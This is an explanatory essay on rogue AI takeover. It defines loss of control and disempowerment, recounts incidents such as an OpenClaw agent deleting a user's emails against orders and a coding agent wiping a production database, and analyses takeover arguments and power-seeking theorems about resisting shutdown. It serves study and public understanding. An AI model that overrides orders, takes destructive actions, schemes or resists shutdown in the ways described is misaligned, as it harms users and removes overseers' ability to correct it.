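# Rogue AI takeover: judging how serious the case is and explaining it to non-specialists

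## What a rogue AI takeover means and where the warning came from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting power over humanity's future against people's will. In a rogue takeover, the systems gain that power by acting against their instructions or outside the limits set by the people responsible for them. This has never happened, and experts disagree sharply about whether it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the full range of opinion, from researchers who think even human extinction is plausible to those who expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The debate has also spread beyond universities. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the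 leading AI companies, called for slower development, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

### How models learn, and what makes an agent

The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. Each is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, and they store what the model has learned. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been adapted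 to a particular use.

Post-training then makes the base model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward sometimes reflects human raters' preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

No one writes down the rules that the finished model will follow. Developers choose the data and the rewards, then test the result, which they cannot fully predict or control. This is the basis for the worry about takeover. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a simple example of how this can arise. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent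 went to the old place and passed the coin by. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned identical rewards, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which of the two the agent had learned. A related fault is reward hacking, where a system gets a high score on a task by a route its designers did not intend.

A chatbot produces text and waits for a person to decide what to do with it. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, so that it can take many actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Software around the model supplies the goal and a record of events so far, the model produces the next step, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the record, and repeats the cycle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026)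 singles out this ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as the important difference from earlier generative AI. An agent's mistake may do damage before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone relies on it.

Agents spread quickly in 2025, and early in 2026 the free agent software OpenClaw and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. OpenClaw was also a good test case for the vocabulary.

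### The terms, and four cases to try them on

| Term | Meaning | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | An AI system acting against the instructions or outside the limits set by those responsible for it | Large harm |
| Loss of control | A state in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain AI systems that matter | A plan to escape |
| Disempowerment | People losing their say over how their societies run, whether AI systems seize it or people give it up by degrees | Any broken rule |
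| AI takeover | AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity's future against people's will | Deaths |
| Extinction | The death of every human being | A takeover beforehand |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects | AI |

**An agent deletes emails against orders.** In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox after it had performed well on a test inbox for weeks. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted more than 200 emails according to TechBriefly (2026), or the entire inbox according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer. The likely cause, according to Windows Central's *Meta's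 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was context compaction. When a long session fills the model's working memory, the software compresses the earlier record to make room. Yue says her instruction disappeared in the compression, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives the same explanation.

This was rogue AI, because the agent acted against an explicit order. It was hardly misalignment in any deep sense, because the agent was still doing the job Yue had given it, minus one restriction. Whether it was loss of control depends on the definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, applies the term whenever humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Yue could not do so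 for a few minutes, so her case qualifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a far higher bar, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Her case falls short of that because she only had to run to another machine.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, found the same split when they compared official definitions. In their example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit orders to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not under the definition in the International AI Safety Report. They propose a scale with three levels instead. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control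 covers the maximal and permanent cases, such as extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from an American threshold for national emergencies. Yue's inbox falls well short of that. The strict usage is safer for judging the takeover case, because a term that covers both a lost inbox and the end of human self-government will mislead some people.

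**A dictator uses obedient AI.** Suppose a ruler runs the police, the censors and the army through AI systems that do exactly as he orders. This is misuse of AI rather than an AI takeover, because no system has gone rogue and the ruler remains in control, however complete the tyranny. It could still be an existential catastrophe if the regime could never fall.

The distinction between a rogue takeover and human misuse of AI matters because the two risks need different remedies. Making AI more obedient lowers the risk of a rogue takeover, but it does nothing to stop a dictator from misusing AI and may even help him. The two risks also need different evidence. ABC7 describes a cyberattack in which hackers, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. The attack is good evidence that people will use AI to do harm, but almost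 no evidence about what AI systems do against orders. The risks overlap in one case. A person could instruct an AI system to escape everyone's control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free of it, and misuse would then lead to a takeover.

**A slow handover that people regret.** Suppose governments and firms pass one decision after another to AI systems over thirty years because the results are better, and no system ever breaks a rule. Then people want the decisions back. If they can still take them back, though with difficulty, the handover was a damaging mistake. If nobody remembers how to do the work, or any country that tries falls hopelessly behind its rivals, disempowerment has become loss of control. The International AI Safety Report calls this the passive form of loss of control and distinguishes it from the active form, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight.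 Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their scale because it is so uncertain.

People agreed to every step, which is a reason not to call this a takeover, but agreeing to each step is different from agreeing to the outcome. One workable definition is that the handover becomes a takeover once people want the power back and cannot get it from the systems that hold it. It is a *rogue* takeover only if those systems act to block them. If readers draw the line elsewhere, it helps if they say where, because much of the apparent disagreement about how likely a takeover is depends on whether this case counts.

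AI systems could take over without causing extinction. They would hold all the power that matters, while people lived on in comfort but were unable to change anything. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks humanity's prospects consist of. People who prize self-government will say those prospects are gone, while people who care mainly about welfare may hesitate. The case also shows a limit of the Apollo scale, which uses economic damage as a proxy for both the severity of an event and its persistence, so a takeover under which the economy boomed would barely register.

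Takeover and extinction need separate arguments. Showing that AI is unlikely to kill everyone doesn't rule out a takeover, and even a good argument that AI will take over needs a further step to show that extinction would follow.

### The warning from 1951 to 2025

The idea that machines could take control is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He questioned what he called a commonplace, that nobody can make a machine to think for them, and ended by saying he expected machines to take control at some stage. He reasoned that once machines could think and learn, they would soon outstrip human powers. He did not explain how they would come to use their powers against people's wishes.

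In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described how people could lose control of a machine. He began with checkers programs that could beat the person who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that a machine can get beyond its maker's effective control without being cleverer overall, if it acts too fast for people to understand what it is doing in time to step in.

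His other point was that people can give machines the wrong goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learns strategy from war games with badly written rules for victory may win on points even if the nation does not survive. He therefore wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". News stories often blur this point. ABC7 reported that Wiener warned intelligent machines would seek to accomplish their own objectives, but most of his examples concern objectives that people chose carelessly. He did also doubt that a machine could be both fully intelligent and fully obedient, and compared it to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master.

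Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom's central idea was instrumental convergence, which holds that AIs with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things, such as stay in operation and gain resources. In his best-known illustration, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have reason to stop people from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and to use everything within reach to make more. Researchers now use the term power-seeking for acquiring resources, access or influence, or resisting shutdown, as a means to another goal. Bostrom also described a system that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Researchers now call this scheming, which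 means behaving well while observed in order to pursue a hidden aim later.

The warning reached a mass public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI. David Krueger, then a researcher at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it.

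Because the statement is so short, the signatures are limited evidence of concern about a takeover. It describes no mechanism, so a scientist who feared terrorists with AI-designed germs could sign it as readily as one who feared a takeover. It also gives no probability. Individual experts have given their own informal estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, nicknamed p(doom), but they don't all mean the same event or time span. Critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected to the emphasis on runaway AI, particularly from people who had put billions into the companies building it. Others argued that speculation about the future drew attention away from harms already occurring.

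Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will have aims that nobody chose and will kill every human being in pursuing them. Most of the reasoning would have been familiar to readers of Bostrom, but the certainty was new.

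### Machines without malice

Fiction portrays AI takeover differently. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt against their makers. In *The Terminator* (1984), machines set out to destroy humanity. These characters have human motives, such as resentment or a will to dominate, and usually have bodies to fight with.

The researchers' claim does not require an AI to have malice, a body or consciousness. The paperclip machine harms people because they are in the way or are made of useful material. It doesn't need a body if it can work through computer networks and through people it pays or persuades. Nor does it need to be conscious, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the dangerous abilities, including deception, purely by a system's outputs and their effects. The nearest thing in fiction is the sorcerer's apprentice,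 a story Wiener himself used, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the spell to stop it.

"Why would a machine hate us?" is a fair reply to *The Terminator*, but it doesn't address Wiener's or Bostrom's arguments at all. A better question for an explainer is whether systems produced by real training would pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Informed people still disagree about that.

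The resemblance to Hollywood films also makes it easy to dismiss a real danger because of how people talk about it. A lurid book title, or a chief executive who warns of catastrophe but keeps selling the product, may be a reason to trust the speaker less, but neither shows that the argument is wrong. Framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first and in what words, can change how an audience receives a claim without changing whether it is true. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over small incidents will lead people to dismiss loss of control as remote speculation.

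It is just as easy to accept a weak argument because the stakes are high. High stakes are a good reason to examine a case closely, and sometimes to take precautions before the evidence is complete, but they don't make any step of the argument more likely to be true. Anyone with a frightening enough story could appeal to them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI avoided both errors in September 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. It declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

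## Setting out the argument as a chain of premises

The everyday form of the fear is that AI will become cleverer than people and take over. This version leaves out most of the argument. Chess programs have been better than any human at chess for decades without taking over anything. To get from cleverness to takeover, someone has to build a system that acts in the world and then put it to use. The system has to pursue something people do not want and succeed despite their resistance. The outcome then has to be lasting and bad. Any one of these steps could fail, and evidence about one may have no bearing on the next.

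Writing the argument as a list of premises, claims that together support a conclusion, lets readers accept some, doubt others and ask for evidence on each. It also gives opponents something to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They are right that no text has everyone's agreement, but several people have set out the argument carefully, and their versions overlap a good deal.

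### Six premises about power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the worry about AI takeover into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. Thorstad gave most of the premises short names in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

| Premise | In plain words | Mostly a claim about |
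|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how power would affect those plans | Technology |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and use such agents | Human choices |
| Alignment difficulty | Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that look good enough to use | Technology |
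| Power-seeking | Some agents in use do seek power in unintended ways and do enormous harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage in all | Motives |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Ability and human choices |
| Catastrophe | Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | Values |

For feasibility, an agent has to excel only at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith claims that safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good on the surface, but not that safe agents are impossible. Power-seeking counts only when it comes from a fault in the agent's objectives, so the argument excludes a dictator with an obedient AI. The disempowerment premise counts the total power that many separate agents gain, so no single system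 has to take over alone.

Paraphrases easily lose these details. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates alignment difficulty as the claim that some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human ones. This version is easier to follow, but it leaves out that people would release a dangerous agent because it seemed safe.

Power-seeking is the premise that separates AI from most other hazards. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it.

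Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. To assess the disempowerment premise, a reader has to suppose that capable agents exist, that people use them and that some are already seeking power, and then ask whether disempowerment would follow. If the premises are numbered 1 to 6, the probability of the whole chain is P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2), and so on to the sixth. The chain is therefore never more probable than the smallest of these factors. Thorstad drops the conditions and treats the premises as separate claims. This is simpler, but a reader who thinks capable agents will never exist must then reject the power-seeking premise too, even if they agree that such agents would be dangerous. Refuting one premise defeats this argument but doesn't rule out other ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

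### A shorter version and a stronger one

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructed the argument in order to look for holes in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Her version has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that goal-directed superhuman systems aim at will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe.
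3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because between them they could take control, either in a rush or by slowly gathering resources.

By "superhuman", Grace means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She assumes that people build such systems, so her argument has no premise about the incentives to build them. Carlsmith limits his argument by definition to agents that plan toward objectives, whereas Grace asks how goal-directed a useful system needs to be. She suggests that a system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without being disposed to do absolutely anything that would raise Walmart's profits.

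In August 2022, she concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. In one of the safe futures she described, most demand was still for systems that turn an input into text or a picture. The spread of agents since 2025 is evidence against that future.

Yudkowsky and Soares do think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely, but only if someone builds superintelligence with something like present methods. As Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of their book, points out, the argument does not apply if progress stops short of superintelligence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, another review, complained of "premises that aren't fully explained", and the logic is indeed easier to see in MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from their Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It has this form:

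1. AI ability does not stop at the human level, and systems that reach it are likely to become superintelligent soon afterwards.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue its goals tenaciously, because nothing else gets long and difficult tasks done in a world full of surprises.
3. Those goals will very likely be wrong, because developers grow models instead of designing them, and training shapes behaviour without reliably fixing aims.
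4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to wipe out humanity and would be able to do it.

MIRI therefore calls extinction the "default outcome", meaning what will happen unless governments intervene to halt the work. The essay's fifth claim is that a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent extinction.

Two ideas turn the worry into near-certainty. The first is that most goals would end in human extinction if a superintelligence pursued them, so it hardly matters which wrong goal a system acquires. The second is that developers get one try. Adler says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard alignment as impossible. But engineers usually get difficult things right by failing and trying again, and MIRI argues that the first serious failure of alignment could kill everyone.

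A reader who doubts either idea can accept much of the rest and still think a takeover less likely. A sympathetic reviewer on the website GreaterWrong, in *Book Review*, would insert "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees. A commenter on the copy of *The Problem* posted to the forum LessWrong thought a takeover would look about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before anyone had superintelligence.

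### Where the versions differ

| | Carlsmith | Grace's reconstruction | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability the AI needs | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Somewhat beyond the most capable human | Superintelligence |
| Strength of the conclusion | A substantial chance | Very likely, if the earlier steps hold | Near-certain without a drastic change of policy |
| Where it ends | Permanent disempowerment | A future about as bad as an empty universe | Extinction |

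Which objections work against which version depends on the top row. Showing that superintelligence is impossible would answer MIRI's argument but not Carlsmith's. Less capable AIs could still cause a catastrophe if there were enough of them. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes how this might happen if millions of AIs of roughly human ability controlled large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, and came into conflict with people.

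Carlsmith first put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to above 10%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response in the near term. They do disagree, but their estimates are not fully comparable because they cover different outcomes and rest on different conditions.

The end state also varies between arguments. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith would probably count the same future as a catastrophe if people had lost power permanently and without agreeing to it.

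### Technology, motives and choices

The premises call for different kinds of expertise. Computer scientists are the people to ask about feasibility and alignment difficulty, and economists and political scientists about incentives. Power-seeking concerns motives, but only in the sense of what a system's behaviour is directed at. Disempowerment depends as much on how people respond as on what the systems can do. Whether the result is a catastrophe is a value judgement, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

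The premises also depend on human choices that their wording partly hides. Someone has to deploy a flawed agent, and after the first trillion dollars of damage, people have to fail to stop the rest. Strong incentives to build something do not guarantee that anyone will build it. Cappelen and colleagues cite human cloning as a case where taboos have held research back, and a similar taboo is one way the argument might fail.

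"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people may ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems may have goals that keep them from doing so, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Most well-known sceptical positions fit one of these stories, and nearly all doubt a premise in Carlsmith's chain.

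| What the sceptic holds | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Present methods cannot produce AI with the necessary abilities | Feasibility |
| People will get what they need from tools that do not pursue goals | Incentives |
| Training will give AI values close enough to human ones | Alignment difficulty |
| Machines have no evolved drive to survive or dominate | Power-seeking |
| People can switch a dangerous system off, or other AIs will hold it in check | Disempowerment |
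| Being succeeded by AI would be no great loss | Catastrophe |
| Governments will ban dangerous AI | The unstated step from incentives to actual use |
| The real danger is people misusing AI | Nothing, unless the sceptic adds that AI never acts on its own, which denies power-seeking |
| Talk of takeover distracts from present harms | Nothing; it is a claim about priorities |

Denying a single premise breaks the chain only if the denial is firm. Someone who gives scientific barriers an even chance of holding has only halved their estimate of the risk. The last two positions also need separate treatment. A person can accept every premise and still think that fraud and biased software should get the money first, and it is a mistake to answer that person with arguments about superintelligence.

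Cappelen and colleagues think their approach shifts the burden of proof, because sceptics now have to say how humanity survives. That seems only partly fair. A sceptic doesn't need to rely on a single defence, since the chance that four moderately good ones all fail may be small. But the defences have to be independent of one another, and they may not be. For example, very fast AI progress would leave less time both to agree on a ban and to learn how to detect dangerous systems.

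### What people actually disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined which kinds of premise divide people in practice. They took nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from 2018 to March 2026, and had three language models extract the guests' conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others.

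On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and 82% of the pairs directly contradicted each other. In those pairs, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Facts made up 39% of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements. The guests mostly agreed on what AI is like now and disagreed about what leads to what.

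Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, so their dispute doesn't depend on the catastrophe premise. They disagree about whether AI abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from one system's failure. LeCun also points out that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that past countermeasures offer no reassurance if the first failure is permanent. Most of this disagreement concerns the disempowerment premise in Carlsmith's chain.

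The most common pessimistic argument in the catalogue, used by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. The most common optimistic reply, used by 10 speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. That reply addresses Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but not Carlsmith's.

The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the percentages depend on language models' judgement. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check did not cover how the disagreements were sorted. The general finding has some independent support. Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months and also found that their differences came more from disagreements about causes and forecasts than about morals.

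### A test for takeover stories

Across all the AI risks that Koçak and colleagues studied, speakers left at least one premise unstated in the reasoning behind 76% of their conclusions. They nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out about a third of their claims about causes and around 40% of their definitions and value judgements. A quick way to test an argument about AI takeover is therefore to look for unstated premises.

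Suppose a hospital chain tells an AI agent to cut costs, and the agent becomes cleverer than its makers, spreads to computers around the world and ends human rule. Of the six premises, this story covers feasibility and incentives, at least in outline. It doesn't explain why nobody noticed the fault in testing, or how spreading around the world would cut the hospitals' costs. The largest gap is between the agent's spread and the end of human rule, when every government, army and rival company apparently does nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this part of its central question: why would the available safeguards, and the possibilities for recovery, fail?

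Grace offers two ways to find a gap that is harder to see. One is to describe the world in which a given step fails. If it is easy to picture an agent that cuts costs ruthlessly and never leaves the hospital's own systems, the story needs a reason why this one did. The other is to replace the AI with a corporation. When she did this to her own three steps, they still seemed to work, since corporations pursue goals, those goals don't match everyone else's, and corporations gather power. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity. The original argument must rely on some difference between AI and corporations, perhaps that the people in a corporation can rein it in, or that corporations are not clever or single-minded enough. The story should state that difference and give evidence for it.

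The test works equally well on reassuring stories. "We can always unplug it" assumes that people would notice the danger in time, that they would agree to act, that no copy is running elsewhere, and that by then they could still manage without the system.

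## Judging whether AI systems would seek power

"We can always unplug it" would be a good enough answer if no AI system ever had a reason to prevent it. Some researchers think that capable systems will have such a reason whatever job people give them. Two of Carlsmith's premises, alignment difficulty and power-seeking, lean heavily on this idea. The usual argument has four steps:

1. A system can be very capable whatever its goal is.
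2. Many different goals give a capable system reasons to stay in operation and gain resources.
3. Training rewards behaviour, so it can produce a system that behaves well for the sake of a goal nobody intended.
4. Such a system has a reason to hide that goal until people can no longer correct it.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from the two axes of a graph, where a position on one axis does not determine the position on the other. The thesis was a reply to people who often feel that a truly intelligent machine would see how pointless it is to fill the world with paperclips.

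Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have all of this skill and use it to count grains of sand. Some philosophers think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom could accept this, because a machine might plan better than any human and still lack whatever faculty is needed to recognise them.

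The thesis is only about what is possible. It implies that intelligence doesn't automatically bring goodness, but it is consistent with every AI system being benevolent. Bostrom also made a bolder claim, that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to create than human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goals by hand, but much less obvious for models that learn from human writing.

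### From playing chess to resisting shutdown

The second step began with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, improve themselves and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to the example of a chess-playing robot. If its goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while it is off, then it should try to stop people from turning it off.

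The argument that an AI system would resist being shut down needs at least six assumptions when written out in full. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed it easily, but it must rely on something that the chess programs on phones lack, because they never resist being closed.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The robot's goal covers how much good chess it plays in future | An ordinary chess program only picks the best move on the present board |
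| It understands that people can switch it off and that it would then play less | It may represent nothing beyond the board, or expect people to switch it on again tomorrow |
| It can do something about the switch or the people near it | Its only possible actions may be chess moves |
| Resisting gets it more chess than complying | People may dismantle a robot that resists |
| It has no other goal or rule that outweighs the extra chess | Its goal may be to play only while its operators want it to |
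| It acts on the reasoning | It may run on habits from training, none of which involve the switch |

The first three are mostly about ability, and developers of AI agents have commercial reasons to make them true. An agent that works on a task for days has to plan ahead, understand its own situation and act on other systems. The rest depend on the agent's circumstances and the effects of its training, so greater ability alone doesn't guarantee them. Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, though he thought them irrelevant to most real systems. He did not conclude that nobody should build autonomous machines, and he said he had seen no evidence that giving them safe goals was extremely hard.

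Bostrom turned the drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of widely useful means is much the same but adds better technology. Even a modest goal may not stop a machine from seeking resources. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check the count again and again, provided the extra checks didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

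Bostrom attached conditions that people tend to leave out when they repeat his argument. The case for unlimited resource acquisition is clearest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology that lets it expand with very little effort. An agent without that technology may find that more resources are not worth the trouble. Bostrom also admitted that the reasoning becomes complicated when several powerful agents have to take account of each other.

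Yann LeCun rejects the idea of such drives. He argues that the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals and does not come with intelligence. An article on the website HumanProgress similarly describes convergence as an over-extended analogy with living things, and argues that properly designed AI has conditional goals under outside control.

LeCun's point about evolution is correct but does not apply to the chess robot, which resists being turned off only because it would then play less chess. Omohundro applied the same logic to companies and committees, which did not evolve by natural selection either. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason. Most people have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because not doing so would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

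The remark about conditional goals is the stronger part of the objection. A robot that aims to play chess for as long as its operators wish has no reason to resist them. But the objection assumes the robot is "properly designed", and that is hard to achieve because developers have to instill a model's goals through training rather than write them directly.

### How far rational choice leads

Even if power would help with nearly any goal, it does not follow that agents will go after it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often pass under the one name:

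- Power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these supports the takeover argument, and it is by far the hardest to establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but hardly anyone wants to rule the world. The gap between finding power useful and being willing to seize it is easy to miss in the paperclip story, because the machine values only paperclips.

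Several researchers have tried to make convergence precise with mathematics. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They describe the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best possible plan would earn starting from s, then the power an agent has in s is

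Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent with unknown goals could expect to do from that state on.

A toy example shows why randomly assigned rewards usually favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or keep running and settle permanently in one of nine other states, and only its final state matters. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten states at random, the "off" state gets the highest reward in one arrangement out of ten, so the best plan avoids shutdown in the other nine. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if one choice leads to a copy of every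 future that another choice offers, and perhaps others, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

The theorem is sound, but Thorstad argues that it gives little support to the takeover case. Avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources to everyone else's detriment. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that getting rid of people might reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

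Thorstad's best objection replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the toy case had 91 sheep-counting states and the nine others, 91% of reward arrangements would favour Dreamland. If a capable agent would therefore choose Dreamland, developers could easily prevent power-seeking by adding one. If it would instead treat all the sheep-counting as one dull outcome, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, including whether it will avoid ordinary shutdown. Treating the 91% as a probability also assumes that rewards are assigned at random, which nobody does with real systems.

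Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea with weaker assumptions about goals. His agents maximise expected utility, meaning they score every outcome, weight each score by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. In his simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same gambles over outcomes and some extra ones. Such an agent never does worse by moving to the more powerful position. Surviving is usually a more powerful position than being destroyed, because a surviving agent can always do nothing and get what it would have got by being destroyed. An agent also gains power when it gets information without giving anything up.

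Most real choices give an agent some options and take away others, and Tarsney proves that convergence has a limit in such cases. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might choose between two kinds of power. Option A lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers A, because it can rule that disaster out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Nobody can say which option an agent is more likely to take without knowing something about its goals, so no single ranking by power can predict every choice.

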